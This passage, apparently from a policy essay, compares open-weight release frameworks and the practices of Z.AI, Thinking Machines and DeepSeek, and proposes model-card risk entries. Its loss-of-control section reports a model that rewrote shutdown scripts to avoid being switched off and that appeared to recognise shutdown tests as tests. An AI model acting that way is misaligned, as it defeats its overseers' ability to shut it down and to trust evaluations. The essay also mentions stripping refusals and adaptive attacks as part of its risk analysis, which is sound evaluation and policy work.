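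### Weak points of the framework

The company had to set its own limit because Tse and colleagues give no scale for the four dimensions. They recommend a holistic judgement rather than a separate test for each. Two honest companies could therefore put Heron in different zones, and a company eager to publish could choose its numbers after seeing the results.

In the framework's defence, nobody has the data for a reliable scale, and an invented one would look more scientific than it was. The dimensions also interact, which separate pass marks could miss. For example, a model that only experts can misuse is much more dangerous if one of them will publish a version that is easy to use. I would still expect a framework to make each developer write down its own limits, with reasons, before testing begins, so that outsiders could dispute them and check whether the developer had changed them.

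A developer following the framework can also count the same danger twice. The framework sets a lower threshold partly because people can modify a published model, but developers are also supposed to test modified versions. A company that has done those tests should lower its threshold only for the missing checks and the wider reach, as in the calculation for Heron.

#### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system, out of the risks they identify. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they will add it if such evidence appears. But the red lines they borrow from the general framework do cover loss of control, so developers have a limit to respect but no explanation of how openness affects the risk.

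Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of a DeepSeek model with and without external guardrails. In the relevant cases, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off 40% of the time without the guardrails and 12% of the time with them. People who download a model get it without the guardrails.

The result has several limitations. It concerns guardrails, and a hosted model without guardrails would presumably behave the same way. The model often showed signs of recognising shutdown tests as tests, so it might act differently in real use. It also had little ability to copy itself or act covertly for long. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say in the findings. Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, although its own framework requires full access to the weights for audits of open-weight systems.

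Tse and colleagues are right that the evidence on loss of control is thin, but their argument for lower thresholds applies to this risk too. A developer can't monitor or switch off a downloaded copy, whether the danger comes from a criminal or from the model itself. A framework should therefore include loss of control and state how uncertain the estimate is.

#### A developer as co-author

The framework presents Z.AI's open-weight release of GLM-5.3 as a good example. But the framework does not specify what evidence should allow a yellow-zone model to move to full publication, which is the hardest question about that release. The green zone requires acceptable risk even without refusals, and Anthropic later removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. A critic could reasonably argue that Z.AI should have waited longer.

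However, a developer knows which precautions are practical, and the framework's main demands would burden Z.AI more than most companies. Tse and colleagues also took advice from outsiders, including Stephen Casper, the lead author of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The best check on Z.AI's self-interest will be whether it publishes its reasoning when it applies the framework to its next model.

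### How three developers decide

#### Z.AI and GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek reported that Gabriel Wagner, a Concordia AI researcher who gave feedback on the framework, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

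Z.AI also started a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The ledger helps defenders, but someone still has to fix the flaws and users have to install the fixes. Two weeks is a short time for that and for outside testing. CAISI finished assessing the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after its weights came out.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use their most capable hacking models. A temporary restriction gives defenders a head start. A lasting one also keeps some attackers out afterwards, but a developer can maintain it only if it keeps the weights private.

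#### Thinking Machines and Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines, the American company founded by Mira Murati, proposes more stages. A developer could begin with API access for a small group, then open the API to everyone under monitoring, and publish the weights last. Before publishing the weights, it could offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights and can cut off abusers. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning because it sells the service, but hosted fine-tuning does offer much of the benefit of open weights without an irreversible release.

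The company tested its models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in three ways. Its staff ran tests for a wide range of harms. Four outside organisations got early access: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests, and repeated the weapons and hacking tests on them. It concluded that neither model was likely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models.

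Inkling skipped some of the public stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the full weights were already on Hugging Face and that hosted fine-tuning was available. The company published its explanation on 31 July. A day after the launch, Willison (2026) found in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Anyone who had to decide in those first two weeks whether to use the model had less evidence than the company.

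Thinking Machines admits that its post is not a complete standard. It has yet to define what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, what should stop the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Tse and colleagues leave much the same questions unanswered.

#### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosting a model and publishing its weights now require separate approvals. The company compares each model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models, assessing hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately.

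- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that field. DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures.
- L2: it equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to a red line, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails, consider a staged release and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
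- L3: it equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a documented margin of safety.

If the risk is still unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

This policy is more specific than the framework because it compares a system with named models, which gives a fairly definite answer. Heron scored 36% and the best open-weight model scored 33%, so Heron would be in L2 for hacking if the leading closed models scored higher. But the tier boundaries move whenever someone else publishes a stronger model. A hacking model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 might have needed the committee's approval in July 2026 but not in September, although it would have been equally dangerous in both months.

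Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek requires each risk estimate to record severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. It is unclear whether a high cumulative contribution could move a model out of L1.

A model can also be placed in a low tier despite having weak safeguards. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight models in every dangerous field it tested, which would probably put it in L1. Yet attacks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's policy can account for this because, as Zhao Pengchao (赵鹏超, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, testers must also assess whether a model tends to use its dangerous abilities and whether the available safeguards are enough.

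In its test without guardrails, DeepSeek turns off the filters on its servers, but the published accounts do not mention removing the refusals trained into the weights. Thinking Machines did remove them, and OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by also training the model to be more dangerous. An attacker can do all three, so DeepSeek's test by itself would underestimate the worst case.

ChinaTechNews also notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models. DeepSeek will give its reasons for each release in the model card, but outsiders may not be able to check how large the margin was.

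### Who should do what

All three companies' policies are about the developer, who has the least control once people have copies of the model. Tse and colleagues cite *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published in July 2024 by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. This guidance distinguishes model providers, those who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists some of the measures in the guidance, including filtering training data, testing for tampering, staging releases, enforcing usage policies and reporting incidents.

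With those roles, and given what each party can see and change, a sensible division of tasks would be:

| Role | Before making the model available | Afterwards | Beyond its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter the training data, test altered versions, choose how to release the model and publish the evidence | Publish corrections, accept reports and study public derivatives | Private copies |
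| Modifier | Name the base model, restate its restrictions and repeat the refusal tests | Apply the developer's corrections and tell users | Flaws in the original training data |
| Host | Scan files, test popular Spaces and require gated access for the most dangerous models | Remove files, stop Spaces and warn the recipients it can identify | Copies on other machines |
| Deployer | Test the finished product where people will use it and add suitable filters | Monitor use, fix failures and report them to the modifier and developer | How others use the same model |

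In the earlier pharmacy example, a modifier who repeated the refusal tests could have discovered that the chatbot would recommend a dangerous dose. If the modifier missed it, the deployer could still have found the fault before customers used the chatbot. Some overlap in testing is useful because any one party may fail to do its part.

Modifiers are the least likely to do their part, since many are individuals who upload a file and don't maintain it. A hosting platform could help by testing whether each new derivative of a popular model still refuses harmful requests, and showing the result on the derivative's page. The platform would have to pay for these short tests, but they would take far less effort than having thousands of hobbyists learn how to test a model. Deployers also need somewhere to report problems. A contact address in the model card would be a start, and each modifier should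 pass on reports about the base model to its developer.

### What an entry for an open model should contain

Each party needs to know what the others have done, and the natural place to record it is the model card. DeepSeek's policy already requires future cards to identify the version, describe the training data, state the known limits and summarise the risk tests and the reasons for release, Cheng reports. An adequate risk entry would need somewhat more. For Heron, it might look like this:

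| Item | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Version and derivatives covered | Version 1.0, identified by the digital fingerprint of its files. The results also cover the company's compressed copy, but no version that others have trained or merged |
| Testers and access | Company staff and a paid outside firm. Both had the weights, and the firm had three weeks |
| Baseline | The best open-weight model on the day of the test, altered in the same way: 33% of attacks succeed |
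| Worst case | 36% succeed after testers removed the refusals and trained the model on hacking |
| Safeguards that survive | Refusals remain in the files, but a skilled person can remove them cheaply. Nothing reliably prevents hacking |
| Who can act after release | The company can publish corrections and platforms can remove their copies. Nobody can recall private ones |
| Uncertainty | Each success rate could be wrong by five points. The number of attackers is a guess, and better tools could raise the worst case |

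The entry should end with a risk characterisation, which here is that publishing Heron will probably lead to about four additional hospital break-ins a month, though the true figure could be several times higher or close to zero. The entry should also name the events that would make it out of date, such as a new training method or a large improvement in the tools people use with the model.

A dataset needs different evidence under the same headings. The publisher of LAION-5B, for example, should have stated which lists of known abuse images it had checked the dataset against, which lists it could not check against, and how it would tell people to delete bad entries from their copies. Someone who publishes a small derivative of a model would probably leave a longer form blank, but could write three lines stating which model it came from, what changed, and whether the refusals still work.

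#### Items in dispute

The baseline is probably the most contested item. Kapoor and colleagues would judge a release by its marginal risk, as Thinking Machines mainly did with Inkling. Seger and colleagues would give more weight to the total danger when a model could cause extreme harm. The entry can give both figures. For Heron, they would be about four added break-ins a month and a total of 43.

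Developers also disagree in practice about how hard they must try to make a model dangerous before calling the result a worst case. Paskov and colleagues found most developers' evaluations inadequate for open-weight models. Mozilla and Andy Jung of TechFreedom object to rules that only large companies can follow or that make no sense for open models. A developer with little money can partly meet both concerns by stating exactly which alterations it tried. It should leave out details that would save an attacker work.

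The entry on outside testing should state what access the testers had, so that readers don't mistake a limited test for a full one. Casper and colleagues argue that API access is not enough for a rigorous audit, though Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek produced useful results through an API.

Researchers also disagree about which safeguards survive open release. Thinking Machines hopes that filtering training data can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, but the results from O'Brien and colleagues and from OpenAI conflict. A developer should therefore claim credit for filtering only if it has tested the filtered model after an attempt to restore the missing knowledge.

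Hugging Face and AI Forensics disagree on how much a host can do about Spaces. An entry for an image editor should record whether anyone has run an automated test like the AI Forensics prototype on the Space that offers the editor.

Few people would object to a framework that states its uncertainty, but they disagree about how to act on it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that governments wait for evidence of significant marginal risk before intervening further, while NIST's draft on misuse recommends a larger margin of safety when an estimate is uncertain. Tse and colleagues point out that estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind an API, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. For a model like Heron, where plausible estimates range from almost no added break-ins to several times the limit, following NIST's approach would mean keeping the weights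 private for longer. That would delay hospitals that wanted to run Heron on their own machines.
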